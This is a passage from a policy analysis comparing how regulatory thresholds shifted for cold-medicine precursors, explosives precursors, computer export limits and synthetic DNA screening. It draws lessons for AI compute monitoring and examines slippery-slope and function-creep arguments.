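GAO tested whether the Oregon rule had caused the fall by comparing the state with others that hadn't adopted such a rule:

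effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (other states after − other states before)

The second bracket removes changes that happened everywhere. GAO used annual figures from 2002 to 2010 and adjusted for factors such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. It estimated that the rule had cut the rate of laboratory incidents by more than 90%. A second method, which compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states, also found a significant effect.

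That estimate is doubtful. Oregon's total had already fallen by 63% between 2004 and 2005, before the prescription rule, so the 90% applies to a small number of laboratories. Washington State had no such rule, yet its incidents fell by 94% between 2005 and 2011, almost exactly as much as Oregon's. Two studies published in 2012 reached a different conclusion from GAO's, and GAO attributes the disagreement to differences in method and data.

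The Mississippi figures are less reliable still. In neighboring Arkansas and Louisiana, the figures fell by more than 50% between 2009 and 2011 without a prescription law like Mississippi's. The DEA also had no money to clean up laboratories from February to October 2011, and local police had less reason to report what they found.

People could also cross a state border. In less than a year, the tracking system recorded over 30,000 purchases in which the buyer showed Oregon identification. For Mississippi the total was more than 172,000 over a somewhat longer period. Some buyers just wanted a decongestant, but Mississippi officials believed that a substantial share of the medicine went to laboratories. Two of Mississippi's neighbours tightened their own rules in response. In 2011 Arkansas began requiring a prescription from anyone without Arkansas or military identification, and in 2012 Alabama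 passed a law aimed at residents of prescription-only states.

Oregon and Mississippi later dropped their prescription requirements for pseudoephedrine. Since January 2022, adults in either state have been able to buy it from a pharmacy by showing identification, and the amount is checked electronically. The federal limits still apply, so pharmacies must still log sales and keep the drug off open shelves.

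### Fewer laboratories, but not less of the drug

Oklahoma's incidents fell by 77% between 2003 and 2005, but some of that drop might have happened without its law. States introduced retail controls at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that already had controls with states that didn't yet. It estimated that the controls reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. In January 2013, the Tennessee Comptroller warned that the laws were too recent and the data too limited for firm conclusions about which ones worked.

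Having fewer laboratories is valuable in itself, because they can explode and they leave toxic waste in homes. Police reported that they affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011. At the time of GAO's study, Oregon officials said they hadn't removed a child from a home with an active laboratory since 2007.

But small laboratories never supplied most of the drug. The DEA estimated that Mexican trafficking organisations, with large laboratories in Mexico and California, produced about 80% of the methamphetamine that Americans used. Some of the Californian laboratories bought pseudoephedrine from smurfing groups, but those in Mexico didn't need American pharmacies. In Oregon, the drug remained widely available after the local laboratories almost vanished.

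Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine and then banned it in 2008, and large producers there switched to other ingredients. Over the following decade, cheap imported methamphetamine displaced much of the remaining small-scale production in the United States. This makes it hard to credit the logbooks with the later decline in American methamphetamine laboratories. The logbooks also now target a much less important source of the drug than they did when Congress introduced them.

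### What the rules cost ordinary buyers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed shops to sell pseudoephedrine without a prescription since 1976, according to Pharmacy Times' *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Takes Aim at Drug Crisis* (2022). It was a common remedy, and the DEA used an estimate of 133 million retail sales a year when it wrote the logbook rules. That is about 5,500 sales for every laboratory incident in 2004, the worst year.

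The DEA assumed that each logbook entry would take two minutes of the buyer's time and two of the seller's. In the states that didn't already have logbooks, the total came to about 4.5 million hours a year, including some time for training records and certification. The agency valued the time at between $73 million and $93 million, depending on how far sales fell. Counting the other states, which had about half the population, would roughly double the hours. The estimate left out time spent waiting behind other buyers who were filling in the logbook, and trips to a second shop because the first had stopped selling the medicine. A small convenience store sold $20 to $40 of the medicine a month, so many had little reason to train staff and keep records.

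Before the federal act, manufacturers had begun replacing pseudoephedrine, mainly with phenylephrine, which shops could leave on open shelves. They often kept the same brand name and a similar box. In 2023 a panel of FDA advisers unanimously concluded that the evidence didn't show that oral phenylephrine relieves congestion at the usual dose. Millions of people had therefore been avoiding the logbook by buying a medicine that probably didn't relieve their congestion. Neither the DEA's estimate nor GAO's study accounted for this.

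Prescription rules had a larger effect on sales. In Mississippi, people bought or obtained by prescription about 749,000 units of pseudoephedrine in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011. GAO couldn't tell how much of the drop came from people making methamphetamine and how much from people with congestion. A patient might get a prescription by telephone, but someone without insurance could have to pay for a doctor's visit.

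### Explosives precursors

A European Union regulation adopted in 2013 limited the strength, rather than the quantity, of certain products that people can use to make homemade bombs. Members of the public could not buy these products above a given strength, but businesses could. Splitting purchases is less useful for evading a strength limit than a quantity limit, because ten bottles of a weak product are still weak. Member states could make exceptions through licences or, in some cases, by recording the buyer's identity. Sellers also had to report suspicious purchases of any size.

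As a result, rules differed between countries, and buyers could shop across borders or online. Under a new regulation passed in 2019 and applied from February 2021, recording a buyer's identity was no longer enough to sell them restricted products. The regulation also covered more chemicals, lowered the permitted strength of one from 30% to 16%, and extended the rules to online marketplaces. Sellers must check that business customers really are businesses, keep the details for 18 months and report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. As with cold medicine, the second law was stricter than the first and reached more sellers, but most of its restrictions concern products that few households need at high strength.

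American efforts stalled at an earlier stage. The bomb used in the 1995 Oklahoma City attack contained ammonium nitrate fertiliser, but Congress didn't order a registration system for buyers and sellers of the chemical until 2007. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a system that would have covered sales of 25 pounds or more and checked buyers against a terrorist watch list. More than ten years later, the department still hadn't issued a final rule. A separate federal programme for security at high-risk chemical sites, which mostly concerned large stocks, lapsed in July 2023 when Congress didn't renew it.

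## Export limits on computers that rose, and DNA screening limits that fell

Unlike a nine-gram limit on pseudoephedrine, a government limit on a technical quantity can come to cover ordinary people as technology improves, even if the rules don't change. A computer just fast enough to count as high-performance in 1992, for example, was slower than an ordinary desktop by 1999. The closest precedents for compute thresholds are two US limits of this kind, which moved in opposite directions. The government raised its export limit on computers nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, but it cut the length at which suppliers should screen synthetic DNA orders from 200 units to 50.

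### Why the computer limit kept rising

In the 1980s the world had only a few supercomputers, nearly all from American firms. Governments wanted to keep them from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their supercomputer sales to other countries. The agreement supplemented CoCom, a group of Western allies that had restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc since 1949.

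American export rules measured computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1992 a company needed a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in Tier 3, a group of countries where the government feared computers would reach weapons programmes. The table shows the fastest computer that a civilian buyer in Tier 3 could receive without an individual licence. The first two limits predate the tiers and applied more generally.

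| Announced | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven changes to the export limit on computers between 1993 and January 2002, an average of one doubling about every ten months. Military buyers had lower limits, starting at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, until the government merged the two sets of limits in late 2000.

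Ordinary computers kept exceeding the export limits. In 1999 a desktop with Intel's Pentium III processor ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, nearly seven times the 1992 limit, and Intel expected to release chips above 5,000 MTOPS the next year, according to the Arms Control Association. Hundreds of thousands of small and medium-sized businesses were likely to buy computers with several such processors. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1995 limit.

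The Commerce Department explained in the Federal Register (1999) that wide commercial availability had made computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable". In the Federal Register (2000), it called 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable control level". It did not say in either statement that such computers would be useless to a weapons designer.

A Stanford University study behind the 1995 increase found that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS was becoming too expensive and less effective, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). Determined buyers could already get controlled computers. After the United States refused to license computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia obtained 16 IBM machines anyway and installed them at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million.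 Russia kept the computers, but after two years of negotiations it agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre.

Competition between exporting countries also pushed limits up. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in early 2002, the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had replaced CoCom, were still at 28,000. American companies could therefore sell a wider range of computers without a licence than their rivals could. That December the group agreed to raise its limit to 190,000 too (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003).

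### Notices, inspections and GAO's objections

Congress was less willing to stop controlling exports of the cheaper machines. In 1997 officials reportedly found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, which had bought it through a Hong Kong distributor without an export licence. That November, President Clinton signed the defence act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. For civilian sales, this restored government review at a threshold less than a third of the licence limit.

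Officials also had to visit each of these computers after delivery to check where it was and how it was being used. The President could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months (Congress later cut the wait to 60 days). The inspection level stayed at 2,000 MTOPS even if the notification level rose, until Congress linked the two in 1999.

China allowed no inspections before 1998, and afterwards its government decided when they could take place. By January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, including some on computers no longer fast enough to need a licence, while China denied inspectors access to some advanced ones. Despite these problems, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 to keep the rules.

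GAO, by contrast, complained that the government kept raising the limits without working out what it was giving up. The 1997 law required the President to show how available computers of the new speed were from other countries, address all their potential military uses, and assess the effect on national security. For the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, officials predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would run at about that speed, would be widely available by early 2002. They had relied on information from the computer industry, and a letter from an industry group had prompted the change. GAO contacted the ten companies that officials had named and found that only Unisys was making such a server. In 2001, exporters had applied for only 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government had approved 15.

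Defense Department officials told GAO that the new limit was "driven by the market" and by what the administration thought it could control. Yet the US nuclear weapons agency had concluded in 2001 that even a 10,000 MTOPS computer would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. Some desktops passed that speed by 2004.

The government never properly measured the harm from allowing exports of faster computers, so the usual summary, that it judged the harm tolerable, is a little generous. There were reasons to think that fast computers alone wouldn't transform a weapons programme, because a country can't reliably simulate a nuclear explosion without data from real tests, and few countries have any. But China and Russia had such data, and they were the main countries the limits were meant for.

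Officials also disagreed about whether a buyer could link ordinary computers together to replace a fast one. The State Department thought clustering had made effective control impossible. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster didn't match a single high-performance machine, and GAO added that running a home-made cluster took a lot of manual work. By 2006, Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, which made the sceptics about control look fairly prescient. The dispute closely resembles the present one about training AI models across many small sites.

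### A new measure in 2006

By then the old unit was also a poor guide to which computers mattered. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could do very quickly because they used them for video and sound. This overstated the scientific ability of such machines by as much as a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with

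adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. A vector computer therefore reached the new limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a computer with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion. The bureau wanted to stop controlling clusters that anyone could assemble while still controlling specialised, expensive machines that few companies made.

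It also deleted a section of the export rules on high-performance computers. The section existed partly because people with personal computers kept needing to know whether the rules applied to them. Now that the limit was so much higher, the bureau expected fewer licence applications and less trouble for these users.

A better measure can keep a limit from affecting ordinary buyers for some years, but hardware keeps improving. One H100 does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so it scores about 10 on the 2006 formula, more than 13 times the limit for an entire computer.

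Tight controls on powerful chips returned in October 2022 with the limits on AI chip sales to China. These limits cover a new kind of specialised hardware from very few makers, so they are consistent with the earlier decision to stop restricting exports of ordinary computers. But consumer hardware is starting to reach the limits again, and at least one gaming card is now above the main export threshold.

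### Why the DNA limit fell

A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it. Sequence length is measured in nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. The supplier screens an order by comparing its sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and by checking who the customer is.

DNA screening in the United States was voluntary at first. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the government published its first guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The executive order of October 2023, which also set the 10^26 threshold for AI training, then made screening a condition of federal research funding. The resulting framework of April 2024 required anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers were to screen orders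 of 200 nucleotides or more at first, and orders of 50 or more from October 2026.

The limit fell because a buyer might split a dangerous sequence into shorter orders, much as people split cash deposits. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says that lowering it from 200 to 50, and having suppliers share information so they can recognise split orders, would help close this gap, and that the industry is ready to do it. Software does the screening, so a shorter length means more computing and more false alarms for the supplier, but nothing extra for a customer whose order raises no concern.

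In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. Screening remained in an uncertain position for a year and a half because the White House did not issue the replacement until 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. The replacement kept the threshold of 50 nucleotides. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order had removed the original basis of both the federal compute threshold and the DNA requirement, but only the DNA requirement has come back, in a stricter form.

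Under the new policy, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers on an official list. To be listed, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has tested. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the earlier framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. A research institution that breaks the new rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

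The policy will take full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so a supplier with only private customers can ignore it. Under the policy, NIST's work depends on available funding, and a later president could change the policy itself. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the entire US market, but neither had become law when NTI wrote, a week after the policy came out.

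Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but pointed out that someone could still spread orders below the new length across several suppliers. His comments appear in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. The limit probably can't go much lower without covering the very short pieces of DNA that laboratories constantly order for routine tests. Sharing information between suppliers would be more useful, though it would also show each supplier more of what its customers are working on.

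Most of the extra screening duties fall on companies that support them. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter from June 2026, called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Its signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Suppliers that already screen have had to compete with others that save money by not screening, and a law would require both to screen. Computer makers in the 1990s, by contrast, lobbied to raise the American export limits because they expected to lose sales to foreign companies if the limits stayed low.

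Foreign suppliers also complicate DNA screening, but the United States may have more influence over them as a customer than it had over rival computer makers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that companies abroad may adopt screening to keep selling in the United States. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are working on similar rules.

Even supporters of DNA screening don't expect complete coverage. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set a 2030 goal of having more than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or the machines that make it screen orders and customers. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and want policies that leave bad actors unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

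### From a few suppliers to many laboratories

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of buying it from a supplier, where someone would have reviewed the order. As more laboratories get these machines, checking a limited number of companies will cover a smaller share of the DNA produced.

Regulators have responded by moving screening into the synthesiser itself. Government guidance from 2023 already asked manufacturers to build it in, and the 2024 framework covered sales of the machines as well as DNA. The 2026 policy goes further by requiring any new synthesiser that a federally funded laboratory buys to refuse jobs that a NIST-tested screener hasn't authorised. The machine may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified.

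This is a form of endpoint surveillance, because a machine on the owner's own bench needs outside approval for what it makes. It has attracted much less opposition than plans to scan people's phones. A synthesiser only makes DNA, and the screener needs to see only the sequence to be made, whereas a scan of a personal computer could also go through its owner's letters and photographs. The owners of synthesisers are mostly laboratories that already have safety officers and inspections.

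The policy doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own, and only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that these machines could be misused. She would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, because scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

### How compute compares

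Compute monitoring faces the same problem as the export limits of the 1990s, because chips keep improving and ordinary computers catch up with any fixed limit. Supporters of narrow monitoring can point out that for nine years the government repeatedly raised its limit instead of regulating computers in homes and offices. But this policy worked only because officials were willing to let China have machines that the government's own experts considered useful for weapons design. A government that believed one small cluster could produce a catastrophe would be less willing to raise its limit.

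Better algorithms are also a reason to lower the threshold for AI, because they reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model. Computer exporters felt less of this pressure. An official who raises the threshold to spare small buyers moves it further above the amount of compute that is dangerous.

Like synthetic DNA, compute comes from a small number of suppliers, but some of them can see more of how it is used than others. A company that runs its own AI model for customers is much like a DNA supplier because it receives each request and can check it cheaply, as AI companies already do. A cloud provider knows its customers but not necessarily what they are doing, and a chipmaker knows even less once a chip has left the factory. American computer makers were in roughly the same position as chipmakers in 1997.

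Whether a small amount of compute is dangerous depends on whether it is used to train a model or to run one. A limit on training can ignore most small owners for as long as dangerous models take a great deal of compute to train, but a few chips may be enough to run one for a single harmful use. The risk of harm from small amounts is also the argument for a very low DNA screening threshold, and it would apply to a dangerous open-weight model as well. But a low threshold is practical for DNA because the supplier can make an inexpensive check, and a downloaded model has no supplier to make one. The nearest equivalent in biology is a benchtop synthesiser that a laboratory bought before the new rules, and so far the government has not applied the rules to those machines.

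## Why some monitoring thresholds fall and others hold

American limits on methamphetamine precursors fell almost to zero in 17 years, while limits on computer exports rose nearly a thousandfold in about ten. Neither change was inevitable, so to predict how compute monitoring will change, we need to explain how one rule makes another more likely.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose. The later decision need not be inevitable, or even a larger version of the earlier one.

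### How one rule can lead to another

A monitoring system is expensive to build but often cheap to extend. Volokh imagines a city deciding whether to put cameras on its street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition, and three-fifths want cameras with face recognition. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30% think they cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote (0.7 × 60%) and fails. A proposal for plain cameras gets 56% (0.7 × 80%) and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost no longer matters and face recognition wins with 60%, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

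A register of AI chips would work in a similar way, but only for some extensions of monitoring. Once an authority has a list of owners, asking them what their chips are running takes little extra work, so monitoring could easily widen from training to other workloads. Lowering the threshold to cover smaller clusters would still take a lot of work, because their owners aren't on the list and the authority would have to find them.

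Registration can also remove legal obstacles to enforcing a later ban. If a government registered guns and then banned them, the register could give police grounds to search the owners' homes. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh says no one can be sure that registration helped cause it.

Evasion can push a government further than it first intended. Some people would rather not have a rule, but once it exists they dislike violations more than the rule itself. Volokh overlooked an example of this when he wrote an article defending cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with hats and sunglasses. That might create pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever was driving, and voters might have rejected such a fine at the start. The precursor laws fit this pattern well, since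 most of them followed evidence that drug makers were using an exempt product.

Small steps may also pass because few people bother to oppose them. Voters and journalists have limited time, and anyone who fights a minor change risks looking like an extremist. Supporters can present an extension as closing a loophole, as the chairman of a House committee did when the November 2026 rule on rented chips came out. But Volokh notes that people sometimes resist many small changes more than one large one. For example, opponents of any tax rise might fight ten increases of two percentage points harder than a single jump from 20% to 40%. Congress cut the dollar threshold for payment platforms by 97% in one step and later restored it, whereas it tightened the precursor rules through five acts. Two cases aren't enough to show that the pace caused the different outcomes.

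Finally, a rule can change what people regard as normal. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed police to track the telephone numbers a person dialled. Volokh writes that when Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people on both sides took the earlier decision for granted and argued about whether the internet was different. He expects this effect to be strongest when an issue seems complicated, few people feel strongly about it, and they trust the authorities. Compute thresholds are complicated, and few people outside the field have a firm opinion on whether 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is the better figure.

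*Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, argues that privacy law makes this worse. The law relies on social norms to decide which intrusions count, so its protection weakens as people get used to being watched. One example in the article is Amazon's Ring doorbell camera. A street full of neighbours' cameras would have alarmed people a few decades ago, but the cameras spread gradually, and Amazon sold more than 1.4 million in 2020.

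Sweden offers a longer test. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), the legal researcher Markus Naarttijärvi describes a law from the early 1970s that allowed preventive phone-tapping of suspected foreign terrorists whom Sweden wanted to deport but couldn't safely send home. It usually applied to no more than three people a year. Official committees refused to extend the power in 1988 and 1989, even though Prime Minister Olof Palme was assassinated in 1986. When the government introduced wider powers in 2007, it cited the old law as proof that they weren't unprecedented. The precedent made the extension easier to defend, but it had existed for more than 30 years, and the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the following years probably did more to cause the change.

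### Function creep

Critics often call this kind of expansion function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. The system starts doing a different kind of job, but the change looks so gradual that people don't debate it as they should. Koops distinguishes creep from innovation by this missing debate.

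By this definition, cutting a cluster threshold from 16 H100s to 8 isn't necessarily function creep, since the register would serve the same purpose but cover more people. Using the register to find out which models people run would be function creep if officials treated the change as a technical update. The November 2026 rule greatly widened export controls, but the government announced the change openly and invited comments, so "creep" describes it poorly.

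An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that such definitions make creep sound exceptional. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so everyone should expect them to expand. This seems truer of a customer database than of a power meter, which can't identify a data centre's users even if officials want it to.

A government can also make monitoring more intrusive by removing safeguards, without lowering the threshold or widening what the monitoring covers. In 2008 Sweden let its signals intelligence agency collect data from cables that cross the border, but didn't let the police direct the collection. In 2013 it gave the police that power, on condition that they received nothing about matters already under criminal investigation. It loosened that condition in 2019 because it found it impractical. Naarttijärvi warns that such changes are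 technical and attract little public interest. In MIRI's draft treaty, the comparable safeguards are the logs of who looked at a developer's data and the ban on inspectors removing it.

### Whether the argument proves too much

The standard objection to slippery-slope arguments is that they would rule out almost any power, since almost any power could lead to a worse one. A country that creates a police force may later arm it, and some countries have become police states, yet few people would choose to have no police. Critics add that a society able to set a sensible limit now can also set one later.

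Volokh accepts that the risk of a slippery slope can't settle every question. He wants people to ask how likely one decision is to bring about another, by what mechanism, and whether the benefits justify the risk. He also points out that people with different views may decide where to draw the later line. A majority will still be able to stop, but it may no longer want to. He therefore defends a presumption against even small restrictions in areas people care about, unless there is strong evidence of their benefit.

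A rule that requires the owner of 100,000 H100s to report them hardly makes it easier to monitor laptops, because it gives the government no information about laptops and no tool for inspecting them. Identity checks on every cloud customer would make it much easier to monitor people who rent a few chips. An early step can also make later ones less likely by provoking opposition, as the $600 threshold did.

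### The earlier cases compared

| Case | Starting threshold | Later threshold | Main reason for the change | Who bore the burden | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment platforms | $20,000 and 200 transactions | $600 | Congress matched an older rule on contractors | Platforms and millions of sellers | Yes, before the IRS applied it |
| Cash reports | $10,000 in 1972 | Still $10,000, worth about $1,260 in 1972 money | Inflation | Banks and their customers | No |
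| Cross-border transfers | $3,000 | $250, proposed | Regulators wanted more records | Small institutions and people sending money abroad | Withdrawn |
| Cash near the Mexican border | $10,000 | $200 | Search for cartel money | Small money-transfer shops | Partly, to $1,000 in eight counties |
| Decentralised crypto trades | No reports | Tax reports | Traders could leave ordinary exchanges | Firms providing websites and apps | Yes |
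| Cold-medicine ingredients | 1 kg | 60 mg a sale | Drug makers used exempt products | Shops and people with colds | No |
| EU explosives precursors | 30% strength for one chemical | 16% | Rules differed between countries | Sellers and some hobbyists | No |
| Computer exports | 195 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS | Ordinary computers became faster | Computer makers | No |
| Synthetic DNA | 200 nucleotides | 50 | Buyers could split orders | DNA suppliers | Interrupted in 2025, then restored |

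These cases can't show how often monitoring thresholds fall. Most of them are in the table partly because a threshold moved or somebody tried to move it. Many other thresholds may have held without anyone writing their history. With only nine cases and several possible causes, it is also easy to fit an explanation to the results afterwards. Volokh suggests studying cases where a slippery slope looked likely and nothing happened. A fairer test would list every reporting threshold in force in, say, 1990 and follow each one, including those that nobody has argued about since.

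It is generally hard to tell whether one law led to another, even within a single case, which is why Volokh left detailed case studies out of his article. For example, even if Congress had never regulated bulk ephedrine in 1988, it might still have put cold medicine behind the counter in 2005, because illegal laboratories were so common by then.

### What separates the cases

When people split transactions to stay below a threshold, governments find it hard to leave the rule unchanged, but they have responded in opposite ways. They lowered the limits for DNA and cold medicine. For cash, they kept the $10,000 threshold and added duties below it. For computers, one reason to give up controls was that ordinary machines were easy to link. Splitting could also weaken thresholds for cluster registration and rented compute, because an owner can divide chips between sites and a customer can divide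 a contract between providers. Inference is even easier to divide. Splitting a training run doesn't legally avoid a training threshold, because the total compute counts wherever the chips are, but a developer can stop just short of the threshold or distil a larger model. To avoid monitoring on personal devices, people would have to use an old or altered machine.

The response to splitting depends a lot on how much harm a small amount can do. In this respect, training is still closer to the computer exports, while running a dangerous model is closer to DNA, whether on a small private cluster, on rented chips or at home.

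A low threshold is practical only if someone can check cheaply, as DNA suppliers and pharmacies with a shared database can. AI companies and cloud providers are in a similar position, so inference and rented compute are the easiest places to add monitoring. Developers can count their own training compute, but outside companies may not see a run on privately owned chips. The same is true of a small cluster once the seller has delivered it. Monitoring could extend to personal devices despite their number, because a handful of companies make most of their chips and operating systems. A government could put the duty on those companies, as California did when it required operating systems to ask for a user's age.

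Monitoring rules seem to last longest when their burden is small and spread across many people. The federal logbook for cold medicine, which takes each buyer a couple of minutes, has outlasted the stricter prescription rules in Oregon and Mississippi. The $600 threshold also spread its burden thinly, but every tax form would have given somebody a reason to complain to Congress. Training thresholds mainly affect rich companies that can lobby, and California's law became narrower as it moved through the legislature. Registering clusters of more than 16 H100s would also affect universities and smaller firms. The November 2026 rule puts much of its burden on foreign companies, which have no votes in the United States. Users barely notice an AI company screening their requests, but a scan of their own devices is much harder to ignore.

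Financial incentives can lead to more monitoring or less. Tax reporting brings in revenue, which gives Congress a reason to keep it, and the reporting rules for ordinary crypto exchanges are still in force. Yet Congress gave up the revenue it had expected from the $600 platform threshold. None of the five kinds of compute monitoring exists to collect tax. Companies that sell or rent chips lose business when controls tighten, so their financial interests mostly favour looser rules.

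Officials can move the thresholds they control faster than legislatures can move those set by statute, in both directions, as they did with the computer export limit and FinCEN's border orders. Congress barred officials from setting the pseudoephedrine threshold below 24 grams, but it could not bind later Congresses, so the ban gave buyers little lasting protection. California and New York need a new statute to change their training thresholds, while the EU needs only a delegated act. Executive orders created and then ended cluster reporting in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security can rewrite its limit on remote access, and AI companies can change how they screen inference without any law. Compulsory monitoring of personal devices would almost certainly need legislation, and in the United States it would face a Fourth Amendment challenge.

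Some thresholds change in effect even though the number stays the same. Inflation changed what the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold covered, and faster processors changed what 195 MTOPS covered, but a limit on grams of pseudoephedrine doesn't change in this way. Nearly all compute thresholds drift. Cheaper chips bring more developers above a training threshold and more owners above a cluster threshold, and with each faster generation it takes fewer chips to reach the 12,000,000 TPP limit on renting. A reporting threshold for inference would cover more users as tokens became cheaper, and the location checks proposed in Congress would come to cover more gaming cards. Better algorithms add a problem that cash reporting doesn't have, because they might make a training run of 10^24 FLOP more dangerous every year.

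### Which compute rules are likeliest to change

The limit on rented compute is probably the most likely to fall, because customers can split contracts between providers, providers already have to investigate their customers, and one agency can change the limit without Congress. The bureau might instead make providers compare their records, which would widen the monitoring without changing the limit. Trade politics could also loosen the rule, as they did for sales of some chips to China.

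Monitoring is most likely to expand to inference. AI companies already screen requests, so a law that required them to do so, or to report more of what they find, would add fairly little cost and wouldn't need a compute threshold.

Training thresholds will probably stay where they are or rise as long as their main purpose is disclosure. Governments are more likely to add new duties than to lower the thresholds, and California's November recommendations would already apply some standards to all AI companies. The threshold for registering clusters depends even more on the purpose of registration. There would be little reason to extend a new American reporting rule for the largest sites to small ones. Under a ban like MIRI's, regulators would have reason to lower the threshold below 16 H100s, because owners could split their chips among smaller clusters and better algorithms could make those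 clusters more capable. But finding the additional owners would be slow and expensive.

Compulsory monitoring of what people run on their own computers is the least likely of these changes, because it would be visible, expensive and easy for determined people to evade. Sweden's experience suggests that it may not stay unlikely. If somebody caused a catastrophe with a model on a home computer, voters might accept monitoring they now reject, and chips that already reported their location would make it cheaper to introduce.
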